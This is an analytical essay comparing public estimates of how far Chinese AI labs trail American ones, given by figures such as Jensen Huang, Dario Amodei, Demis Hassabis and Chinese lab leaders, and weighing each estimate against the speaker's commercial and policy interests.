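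Huang warned against complacency about chips, saying that China's semiconductor industry had been doubling every year while the industry elsewhere was growing by 20 to 30 percent, and that at such rates it "doesn't take long to catch up". If China makes about four percent as many AI chips as Nvidia, as Jake Sullivan said in October 2026, catching up at Huang's growth rates would take between six and seven and a half years. This estimate assumes that AI chip production grows as fast as the whole industry, which includes many simpler products. It also covers only the number of chips, and China's chips could still be worse when the numbers are equal.

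"Generations ahead" is a good sales pitch to Nvidia's customers, but it is an awkward claim for Huang to make in Washington. If Chinese chips are generations behind, every Nvidia chip sold in China gives a Chinese lab something it can't get at home. Huang made the remark on the same day that he met President Trump and, separately, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, while his industry was lobbying for limited chip sales to China, according to Fortune (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, didn't consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on the question. Kennedy had good reason to discount Huang's advice about selling chips, but Huang's description of the gap that day was fairly accurate, and part of it worked against his own case.

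### Whether China already has enough computing power

In *Jensen Huang* (April 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Huang about chip sales to China for more than half an hour. Patel said he had no settled view and was playing devil's advocate. He began with Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. He asked Huang, if Chinese labs had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies, wouldn't that threaten the United States?

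Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary computing power, and that China had plenty of it. China had already passed the threshold that worried Patel, so withholding American chips would achieve nothing. He gave several reasons:

- **Energy.** China has power to spare, so it can link four or ten times as many weak chips together. Its factories can make chips on a 7-nanometre process, which Huang considered roughly equal to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and labs had trained most current models on Hopper.
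- **Supply.** Huawei had just had a record year and had shipped "millions" of chips.
- **Engineers.** Half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. Huang said that better transistors improve computing by about 25 percent a year, while better algorithms can bring a tenfold gain.

Patel answered most of these points. He said spare electricity is useless without chips, and that by some estimates China could produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Huawei's 910C chip has a half to a third of the computing power, memory or bandwidth of Nvidia's H200. Huang replied that Chinese firms "use twice as many", but that requires China to make twice as many, and the two disagreed about whether it could. Patel also thought China's skilled researchers were a reason to worry about chips, because computing power makes researchers productive. He added that the leaders of Chinese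 labs say they are short of computing power.

The measurements support Patel. About 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and roughly 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI estimates that Croucher cites. Epoch also estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Epoch's range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, but even the low figure suggests that Chinese buyers don't think they have enough. Huang told Patel that the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, far above Epoch's ratio of about seven to one. If Huang's figure were right, it would be even harder to believe that China has plenty.

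Huang has also changed his account of smuggling. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. In December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did, regretfully, believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Huang and Patel disagreed partly about what "enough" computing power means. Huang meant enough for China to train a model like Mythos at all. Patel accepted that it eventually could, but he cared about who got there first and how many copies they could run. Anthropic had reached that level early and was holding the model back while American companies repaired their software, and a shorter lead would have left those companies less time. A country can have enough computing power to reach a given level and still reach it months after a rival that has more. Kimi K3 came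 fairly close to Mythos's level in July 2026, but was about five points short on Epoch's index.

Patel also noticed that Huang seemed to be arguing both that China would eagerly buy Nvidia's chips because they were better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang saw no conflict, because people without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese firms buy from Huawei, but it doesn't show that they do equally well with Huawei's chips. When Patel pressed him, Huang said that "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" By then he had dropped the claim that the sales would make no difference to China and was arguing only that America would gain more from them.

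Huang's statement that "China has enough" fits Nvidia's interests better than any of his others, because if it were true, each sale would earn money without strengthening a rival. It also has the weakest evidence.

### Keeping developers on American technology

The benefit Huang had in mind comes from software. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, its programming platform, and they prefer to write for the chips most people already have. Huang said that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that China contributes more open models than any other country. He argued that if the controls push those developers onto Huawei's chips, their models will run best on those chips, and customers in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia who download the models will then buy Chinese hardware.

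At CSIS he cited 5G mobile networks as a precedent. Other countries thought they had isolated Huawei, but it had a billion Chinese phone users to itself, grew large by serving them, and exported its equipment around the world.

Patel replied that selling in China doesn't secure a market. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products there for years, but Chinese carmakers and phone makers now dominate. AI labs can also switch chips. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. To win customers abroad, Chinese 7-nanometre chips would have to beat Nvidia's, which will be several manufacturing generations newer.

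Huang said computing is "not a car". People can change car brands easily, but some processor designs have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them. He also thought manufacturing generations matter less than people suppose. By his account, transistors improved by about 75 percent between Hopper and its successor Blackwell, while the complete system became 50 times better, mostly through design and software. This supports his argument that China could compete using older factories. But if Nvidia's design adds that much, Chinese labs would gain a great deal from buying its chips, which is what supporters of the controls fear.

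The argument is probably stronger for small customers than for the leading labs. Anthropic can pay engineers to adapt its models to a new chip, but a hospital or start-up that downloads a free model is more likely to use whatever hardware the model already runs on.

Events since then support Huang's account of the problem better than his solution. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China, as he predicted, and he told the Associated Press that the Chinese competitors had become "giants". But Nvidia's sales didn't recover when Washington let it sell there again, because Beijing preferred domestic chips. Huang could argue that the controls caused that preference and that the permission came too late, but Beijing might have backed Huawei anyway. Either way, lifting the restrictions is no longer enough to keep Chinese developers on American chips.

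### "Zero possibility"

Investors sold Nvidia's shares in July 2026 after Moonshot released Kimi K3, because they feared that cheap, efficient models would need fewer chips. Huang then told the news site Axios that there was "no scenario where China runs U.S. companies off the road" and put the possibility at zero (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*). Eight months earlier he had said that China was going to win.

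Huang was making a different comparison. Companies can survive in a market where a foreign rival has the best product, and he now also rejected the idea of "a race with an endpoint". But Nvidia's interests had changed too. In November 2025 it wanted permission to sell chips in China, whereas in July 2026 it needed to reassure investors, and some of Trump's officials and American labs wanted to shut Chinese models out of the United States. Hours before the interview, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said the government was considering sanctions over stolen intellectual property. An alarming estimate of China's progress would have made such measures more likely.

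Huang's economic argument was that "free AI should be great for chips". That depends on how much more people use AI as it gets cheaper. If a new model needs a tenth of the computing power for each answer, demand for chips falls unless people ask for at least ten times as many answers.

Sales figures so far support his view. Investors had the same fear in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since more than doubled. Its sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses, which include many of the companies most likely to use open models, nearly tripled in the year to October 2026. That doesn't prove that cheap models caused the growth, because the largest technology companies were also spending heavily on data centres for other reasons.

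Open models also help Nvidia because businesses that run these models themselves usually don't design their own chips and are more likely to choose Nvidia's. In comparison, Google and Anthropic trained two of the three best model families on Google's chips, as Patel pointed out. In November 2026, Nvidia also announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

Huang gave reasons unrelated to sales. Outside researchers can inspect open models and find their weaknesses, and companies can run them in isolated systems that Beijing cannot reach. He also thought a world that depended on a single model would be easier to attack. These are serious arguments, and some people with no stake in Nvidia make them too. But they don't support the forecast of "zero possibility", because nobody can predict competition between companies with such certainty.

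Huang gave no estimate of the gap in his written testimony of 3 December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). He told the senators that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, that the world should build its AI on American technology, and that open models matter for innovation. He admitted that until recently he had not seen clearly enough how Nvidia fitted into geopolitics. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said in her opening attack that Huang had boosted profits by putting national security at risk, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Saying "nanoseconds" would have been awkward at a hearing about smuggling, because it would have raised the question of how much smuggled Nvidia chips had helped China.

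### AMD, ASML and Huawei

Other chip companies with business in China make some of Huang's arguments, but they don't agree with him about the size of the gap. AMD took a charge of about $800 million in 2025 when the U.S. government restricted the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market. That May, AMD chief executive Lisa Su told a Senate committee that if the world couldn't adopt American chips, other technologies would take their place, even if they weren't yet as good. Huang makes the same argument about developers, but Su didn't claim that China was close.

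ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features on the most advanced chips. It has never been allowed to sell them to China, but it sells older machines there, and China provided more than a third of its revenue in 2024. That December, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Dutch newspaper NRC that the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West.

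ASML wants to sell in China as much as Nvidia does, yet Fouquet's estimate is much larger than Huang's. Fouquet was talking about chip manufacturing, not AI models. His estimate also suits ASML, because if the EUV ban already holds China back by a decade, governments have less need to restrict the older machines that ASML still sells there. Fouquet's predecessor, Peter Wennink, sounded more like Huang in January 2023, when he warned that China would eventually develop the machines itself if it couldn't buy them.

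Huawei, a target of the US export controls, has both played down and promoted its chips. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the Chinese newspaper People's Daily in June 2025 that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's individual chips were still a generation behind, though linking many of them could make up the difference. Ren had a reason to be modest, because the US government had recently warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break American rules. But his account of the chips was close to the one Huang gave at CSIS that December, although the two companies are direct competitors. By September Huawei was advertising a system that would link up to 15,488 chips, with connections up to 62 times faster than those Nvidia had planned for its next generation, according to Windows Central. That comparison doesn't cover the speed of the chips themselves.

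## Leaders of American AI labs

Nvidia usually gains if people believe that China is close behind. American AI labs gain from a large lead when they talk to investors and customers, because it lets them charge more and helps to justify their valuations. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* therefore treated Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 as a threat to American labs' prices. But labs that want Washington to block chip sales, punish distillation or overrule state AI laws have a better case if their lead is small or shrinking.

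| Company | What a large American lead helps | What a small or shrinking lead helps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its share sale and the prices it charges businesses | Tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation |
| OpenAI | Fundraising and subscriptions | A federal override of state AI laws, and freedom to train on copyrighted text |
| Google | Its share price and cloud sales | Much the same requests as OpenAI's |
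| xAI | The share price of its owner, SpaceX | The argument that latecomers can catch Anthropic and OpenAI |

### Amodei's "7-10 months"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an unusually detailed estimate in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. He wrote that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models that were "7-10 months older" while spending considerably less.

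The model he meant was not R1 but DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024 and on which DeepSeek built R1. He compared it with Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before, which leaves seven to ten. Other ways of counting, all based on comparisons in the same essay, give very different answers:

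- **Release dates.** Anthropic released Sonnet in June 2024, so V3 followed it by six months.
- **A full match.** Amodei thought V3 was still worse than Sonnet, by a factor of about two in training cost. He also guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling fourfold a year, and at that rate a factor of two takes six months. On a constant budget, DeepSeek would have matched Sonnet 13 to 16 months after Anthropic trained it.
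- **R1 instead of V3.** Amodei wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 about four months before R1, and the full version about six and a half weeks before.

So one essay can support a lag of anywhere from six and a half weeks to 16 months. Amodei preferred V3 because reasoning models were new, and a lab with a strong ordinary model could cheaply turn it into a good reasoning model. He expected this to be temporary, because the leaders would soon spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on that stage of training. Measurements over the next year supported his view. On Epoch AI's index, China's lag was 8.5 months at the end of 2025, much longer than when R1 appeared.

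In a reply headed *Anthropic CEO* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a critic objected that Amodei had compared V3 with two different versions of Sonnet. The critic said the one that was much better than V3 at coding was a newer version, released in October 2024. If that is right, Anthropic's lead in coding came from a model only about two months older than V3, and the seven to ten months apply only to tasks on which V3 came close to the original Sonnet.

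Amodei's estimate suited Anthropic. The lead was long enough to reassure investors while Anthropic was raising money, just after Nvidia's share price had fallen about 17 percent over DeepSeek, and short enough to make China "a serious competitor", which Amodei needed for his main argument, that the United States should tighten its chip controls. He also gave reasons for tighter controls that don't depend on what Anthropic earns. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, thought it would take millions of chips to build, and feared what the Chinese government would do with it. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, not far short of what the big American labs had, so he didn't think its success showed that chips no longer mattered.

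### "Several months", "a few months" and 12 to 24 months

In that essay Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models. Distillation has since become central to Anthropic's explanation of why China is close. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the United States led at the frontier and that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", meaning AI chips. He also said Chinese labs were using distillation to "freeload" on American ones.

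Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, put American models "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones, but said such estimates are uncertain. In its good scenario, Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In its bad scenario, Washington does neither, and Chinese models are "only a few months behind".

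"At least several months" and "only a few months" differ little. In late July, Amodei wrote in a statement for Anthropic that distillation can bring the Chinese frontier "to within a few months of the US frontier". By that description, the situation in 2026 already roughly matched the bad scenario for 2028.

Anthropic didn't show how it got to 12 to 24 months, but it cited an estimate that with stricter controls America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A rough calculation can turn that ratio into time. If the leader always trains with *R* times as much computing power as the follower, and its effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows by a factor of *G* each year, then

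lag in years = ln *R* / ln *G*.

If *R* is 11 and efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, the lag is about 21 months. If training budgets also triple every year, *G* is 12 and the lag is just under 12 months. Anthropic's range is therefore reasonable if the ratio of 11 is right and also holds for individual training runs.

The same formula overstates the gap today. The United States has added roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, which implies a lead of nine to 17 months, but evaluators measured about six to eight months in 2026. Anthropic would attribute the difference to distillation and to Chinese labs' use of data centres abroad. Another possible reason is that labs use much of their computing power to serve customers, and American labs have more of them, so their advantage in training may be smaller than seven to one. If that is the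 main reason, tighter controls would extend the lead by less than Anthropic hopes.

### Forecasts that China would need until 2027

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. That month, its CEO Dario Amodei said China would match Mythos within a year, according to an AI-generated article, gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic wrote that many other AI companies might have models of that class within six to 12 months, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). It was giving access to about 150 more organisations, including power and water companies, so that they could fix their software before then.

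Anthropic's forecast of six to 12 months ran from 2 June, so it implies a lead of eight to 14 months from the day the company announced Mythos. It covered companies of any nationality, and OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, had already drawn level on Epoch's index in April. By that measure, the forecast was too long for OpenAI when Anthropic made it.

In June, Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI, similarly forecast that China would match Mythos in early 2027. The founder of Z.ai, a Chinese lab, replied that it would happen sooner.

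Both men had something to gain. Z.ai's shareholders would like to hear that Chinese labs are about to reach the American frontier. Musk was talking about a competitor's model, and Anthropic would look less special if China could match it soon. But Musk also gave a substantive reason to take China seriously when he told the podcaster Peter Diamandis in January 2026 that, on current trends, China would far exceed the rest of the world in AI computing power because it was adding so much electricity. Jensen Huang makes the same point about energy, but in both cases the argument is weakened by China's shortage of chips, which extra electricity doesn't fix.

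When Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and many others hadn't expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months. K3 came close, but it scored five points below Mythos on Epoch's index, a gap equal to a little over four months of progress. The release made the Z.ai founder's answer look better than Musk's, but it didn't settle the question.

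Amodei and Musk are rivals with different interests, yet both expected China to need until about 2027, so their interests don't explain the error well. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to exaggerate its lead, but its June forecast was a warning to hurry, and a shorter forecast would have made that warning stronger. It seems more likely that the lab leaders all underestimated how fast Moonshot was moving.

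Anthropic was still giving different impressions of the gap in the week of K3's release. Hours before the release, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly through distillation. Two days after the release, *AI Leaders Discuss US-China Gap in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Performance Golf, 2026), a machine-written news summary, reported an unnamed Anthropic executive's view that the company's models were six to 12 months ahead. This is a weak source, and the executive may have spoken before K3 came out. The two statements are compatible, since a lead of six to 12 months can be shrinking rapidly, but the second is much more reassuring.

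### The charge of protectionism

Chinese commentators say Amodei's warnings are about money. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, he called for measures against China that he believed would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who called the argument groundless. Xiang also found it contradictory, because Amodei admits that slowing AI down worldwide would require China's cooperation. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so it also has an interest in the dispute.

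Anthropic had already answered the second point in May, arguing that China is more likely to negotiate about safety when the United States has a large lead, and that a close race pushes both sides to skip precautions. That position is coherent, but China might refuse to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

The charge of commercial motive is harder to dismiss, because chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would weaken some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. But Amodei opposed an obvious protectionist measure in July, when some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without addressing the dangers he cared about, because criminals and the Chinese army would ignore it. According to Park's *Amodei Draws the Post-K3 Policy Line*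 (2026), he published this on the day Moonshot released K3's weights, when a ban would have been most useful to Anthropic.

Anthropic also gave up some revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic therefore probably means what it says about China, and its position on chips also serves its interests.

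### OpenAI's "not wide" lead

In March 2025, responding to a White House request for input on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed America's lead was "not wide" and was narrowing. It asked the federal government to override state AI laws, support new data centres, adjust export controls and protect AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI wrote that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones couldn't.

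OpenAI was right that the lead was narrowing. R1 had appeared within weeks of o1, whereas Chinese developers had needed 14 months to pass GPT-4. But not all of OpenAI's requests follow from that. It would have wanted the copyright exemption anyway, since The New York Times had been suing it over training data since 2023. The trend also soon reversed, and China's lag grew for most of the second half of 2025. Since OpenAI asked for permanent legal changes because the lead was narrowing, it should have to explain what happens when the lead widens again.

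Google and Anthropic answered the same consultation. Google also wanted a federal override and room to train on copyrighted text, but it complained that the Biden administration's export rules overburdened American cloud companies like itself. Anthropic wanted stricter export controls. Each of the three companies used competition with China to support policies that suited its own business.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that it was hard to say how far ahead America was, but that the lead was not a huge amount of time. That August he told reporters that the question of who was ahead was too complicated for a single answer, because China could probably build some kinds of computing capacity faster, and research and products had to be compared separately. He also doubted that export controls on chips would work, since China could build its own factories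 or find ways round the rules. Amodei saw a similar gap but thought the controls would work.

Altman responded by competing for developers. OpenAI had just released its first open-weight language models in years, and he said that otherwise much of the world would have built on Chinese ones. By February 2026 OpenAI was also asking for help against distillation. It told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek was trying to free-ride on American labs' work.

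### Hassabis's six months

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave two estimates in January 2026. On 16 January he told a CNBC podcast that Chinese models were "maybe" only "a matter of months behind", closer than people had expected a year or two earlier (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). A few days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he put the gap at about six months.

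"A matter of months" could mean two or ten, so the Davos figure is more useful. It is near the seven-month average gap Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, though a little shorter than the gap on Epoch's index at the time.

Hassabis also said that Chinese labs had shown they could catch up but not that they could invent something new beyond the frontier, and that inventing something is about 100 times harder than copying it. If so, the backward-looking lag can shrink almost to nothing without China ever taking the lead. The distinction makes Google look good, since its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It also has some basis, because a lab that knows something is possible can avoid most of the dead ends. But Chinese labs do invent things. Amodei had credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" in making models cheaper to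 train and run. By January 2026, though, Chinese labs hadn't used an invention to pass the best American models.

Hassabis's estimate is the hardest of the lab leaders' estimates to explain by self-interest. Google was doing well, and Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) credits him with making OpenAI declare a "code red". A longer lead over China would have pleased Google's investors more, and Hassabis wasn't using the figure to ask for a particular policy.

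### Leads between American companies

The leads that matter most to investors are often the ones between American companies. In January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, Altman answered questions on Reddit and wrote that OpenAI would produce better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". The admission had no obvious benefit for OpenAI, which makes it more believable, and it turned out to be true. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, he declared a "code red" and told his staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT.

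Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, told CNBC in April 2025 that Microsoft's strategy was to play "a very tight second", and that it was cheaper to wait three to six months for others to reach the frontier first. If the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, waiting three months cuts that cost by about 30 percent and waiting six months halves it.

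Suleyman may have believed in the waiting strategy, but it also suited Microsoft's position. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI and the right to use its models, and its contract with OpenAI limited how far it could pursue the most advanced AI alone. The two companies loosened that limit in October 2025, and within weeks Suleyman announced a team to build "superintelligence".

His argument also shows that a lag doesn't always mean a lack of ability. A company can be six months behind because it can't do better or because it has decided that being first isn't worth the money, and test scores look the same either way.

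Investment analysts don't expect any model to stay ahead for long. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, mainly because it pursued business customers early, but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gave benchmark leads a half-life of six to 12 months, so between a quarter and half of a lead remains after a year. PitchBook's analysts put more weight on switching costs, because a business that has built its systems around one company's model won't move whenever another model scores a few points higher.

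Anthropic's results that year fit this. Its revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still calls that slow by the company's standards, and attributes the slowness partly to a period when its models were less competitive with OpenAI's. Customers noticed the difference in quality, but most stayed.

### What Anthropic told investors

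An American company has to file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in the form, and the law that protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits doesn't cover a first share sale. This makes companies careful about facts, but it also makes them list every danger they can think of, because a company that warned of a problem is harder to sue when the problem occurs.

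*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe Anthropic's risks. The filing is therefore a good source on how Anthropic could lose its lead, but a poor one on how likely that is. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) covers the risks that involve China, but none of those in the summary comes with an estimate of the gap in months.

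| Subject | What Anthropic told policymakers | What it told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | They are essential, and the government should tighten them | Changes to them could affect the price and supply of its own computing power |
| Distillation | It keeps Chinese labs close, and the government should punish it | It could make Anthropic's products less distinctive and help rivals to undercut them |
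| Safety rules | All sufficiently capable models should go through mandatory testing | Stricter Western rules could let rivals in less regulated places move faster |
| Staying ahead | America could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028 | Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research |

The last row relies on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing.

The two accounts of distillation match. This counts in Anthropic's favour, since it would have had reason to play down the threat to investors if it thought it could. The accounts of safety rules are harder to reconcile. Amodei answered in his July statement that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. China's participation would mostly remove the risk described to investors, but without it Anthropic would be asking for rules that it had told investors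 could help its competitors.

The filing also shows that Anthropic doesn't control how officials use its arguments. In May, Anthropic warned that the Chinese government could do great damage with a model as capable as Mythos. In June, the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend all customers' access to them until the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic warned investors that this could happen again.

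Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to allow the military every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic is still fighting the label in court. The dispute gives Anthropic an extra reason to present itself as a defender of America's lead over China, but Amodei was making the same case for chip controls a year before the dispute began.

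The main difference between the two columns is the rivals Anthropic describes. It talks to policymakers mainly about China, but to investors about every competitor, including OpenAI and Google. This affects what Anthropic could do with a lead over China. In May it argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. But according to Mowshowitz, it told investors that it would not slow down alone, and that most of its proposals for pacing AI development would have to apply to the whole industry. If so, Anthropic would not use even a long lead over China to slow down unless its American competitors did too.

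## Chinese and European developers

Several leading Chinese developers have said publicly that they trail American labs, even though their customers and shareholders would like to hear that they have caught up. One of the firmest denials that China is behind came from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI lab Mistral.

### The Beijing summit of January 2026

At the AGI-Next summit, held on 10 January 2026 by Tsinghua University and the Beijing lab Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), panel moderator Li Guangmi asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question, because speakers at such events aren't supposed to pour cold water on everything. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20 percent and called that "already very optimistic", according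 to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* both reported a more pessimistic answer, "less than" 20 percent. A second translation, in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), also gives exactly 20 percent, so that is probably what he said.

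Lin was forecasting who will come first, not estimating a lag. A Chinese lab could stay one month behind for five years and never lead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American, so Lin's one-in-five chance that a Chinese lab will lead is fairly generous to China.

Lin's main reason was computing power. He thought the United States might have ten to 100 times as much as China, and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while at Alibaba serving existing customers took up most of the chips. The gap in computing power for research matters more than the overall gap. If an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese lab and spends half of them on research, while the Chinese lab spends a tenth, the American lab has 50 times as much computing power for research. American labs have more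 customers to serve, which could shrink their advantage in training, but by Lin's account the way labs divide their chips widens it.

Lin's range of ten to 100 times is probably too high for the two countries as a whole, because the United States has added about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. It also implies a longer lag than the 8.5 months measured at the end of 2025. If effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, a leader with ten to 100 times as much should be 11 to 22 months ahead. Lin offered one possible explanation, which is that labs short of chips have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware, while rich labs have little reason to.

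Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, warned against concluding from China's successful open-weight models that it had overtaken America. He said the gap might still be widening, because American models are mostly closed. "We're playing in open source to make ourselves feel good," he said. eWeek reported his reason as the United States having many models "not released to the public".

If Tang meant closed models that anyone can pay to use, such as GPT-5.2, the measured gap already includes them because evaluators can test them. Only rankings of open models would then overstate China's position. If Tang meant models that the labs keep to themselves, the measured gap is too small. ChinaTalk's translation and the quotation in The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains* both support the first reading.

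Tang was right on either reading that China's lag was growing. On Epoch's index, calculated only from released models, the lag had more than doubled since late July 2025. One strong Chinese release would have cut it again, so his warning described the previous five months better than it described a lasting trend.

Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was the optimist on the panel. He thought there was quite a high chance that a Chinese company would take the lead, because Chinese teams quickly reproduce others' discoveries and often improve on them, as they did with electric cars. The Decoder reported that he considered three to five years a realistic time for China to catch up, but that period came from Li's question. His optimism depended on China solving its shortage of advanced chipmaking machines, finding business customers who pay more, and producing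 more researchers willing to take big risks. When Li asked which company was most likely to lead the next new approach to AI by 2027, Yao named OpenAI.

Yao and Lin disagreed about the odds but described much the same situation. Yao said Chinese labs can master a method within months once someone has proved it works, but few of them explore unproven methods. Demis Hassabis made the same distinction between copying and inventing a few days later, but Yao, unlike Hassabis, had no reason to favor Google.

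Yao also complained that Chinese labs care too much about leaderboards. He praised DeepSeek for caring less, and said that Anthropic's Claude didn't always top the coding rankings although everyone knew it was among the most usable models. If he is right, lags calculated from public test scores understate how far Chinese models trail in practical use. Epoch's finding that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks is consistent with this.

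### Earlier admissions by Tsai and Liang

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, had given a much larger figure in April 2024, when he told a podcast run by Norway's sovereign wealth fund that Chinese firms were possibly two years behind the leading American ones. Epoch's measure supports a shorter lag, since no Chinese model had yet passed GPT-4, which was then almost 13 months old. A long lag was convenient for Tsai because Alibaba had blamed American chip controls when it called off plans to list its cloud business separately five months earlier, and he said in the same interview that the controls were hurting that business.

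DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that people often put the gap between China and the United States at one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He said China should become a contributor "instead of freeriding" on other countries' inventions, according to ChinaTalk's translation.

Liang also described the lag in terms of efficiency. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they got less out of the same data, for a total of four times as much. If the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold a year, as Dario Amodei guessed in 2025, that gap amounts to about one year, the low end of the range Liang quoted.

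Liang had fewer reasons than Tsai to distort the truth. His hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, so he had no outside investors to reassure. He did want advanced chips, and said that the bans on them were a problem for DeepSeek but money was not. He was also competing for researchers, and a call for Chinese originality may have attracted some. But he could have pursued both aims without naming a factor of four, which made his own lab look inefficient.

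### Kai-Fu Lee's estimates, 2024 to 2026

Kai-Fu Lee ran Google's business in China and now chairs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. In 2023 he founded 01.AI, an AI company in Beijing. He has estimated the gap many times.

| Date | Lee's estimate | Its basis | 01.AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 6 months | Age of the models that still beat China's best | Promoting its own large model |
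| October 2024 | 5 months | Age of the OpenAI model that 01.AI had just passed | Launching a new large model |
| March 2025 | 3 months in some core technologies, ahead in others | His judgment after DeepSeek's R1 | Building its product on DeepSeek's model |
| 2026 | 6 to 9 months | The usual lag in past years | Installing AI systems on customers' own computers |

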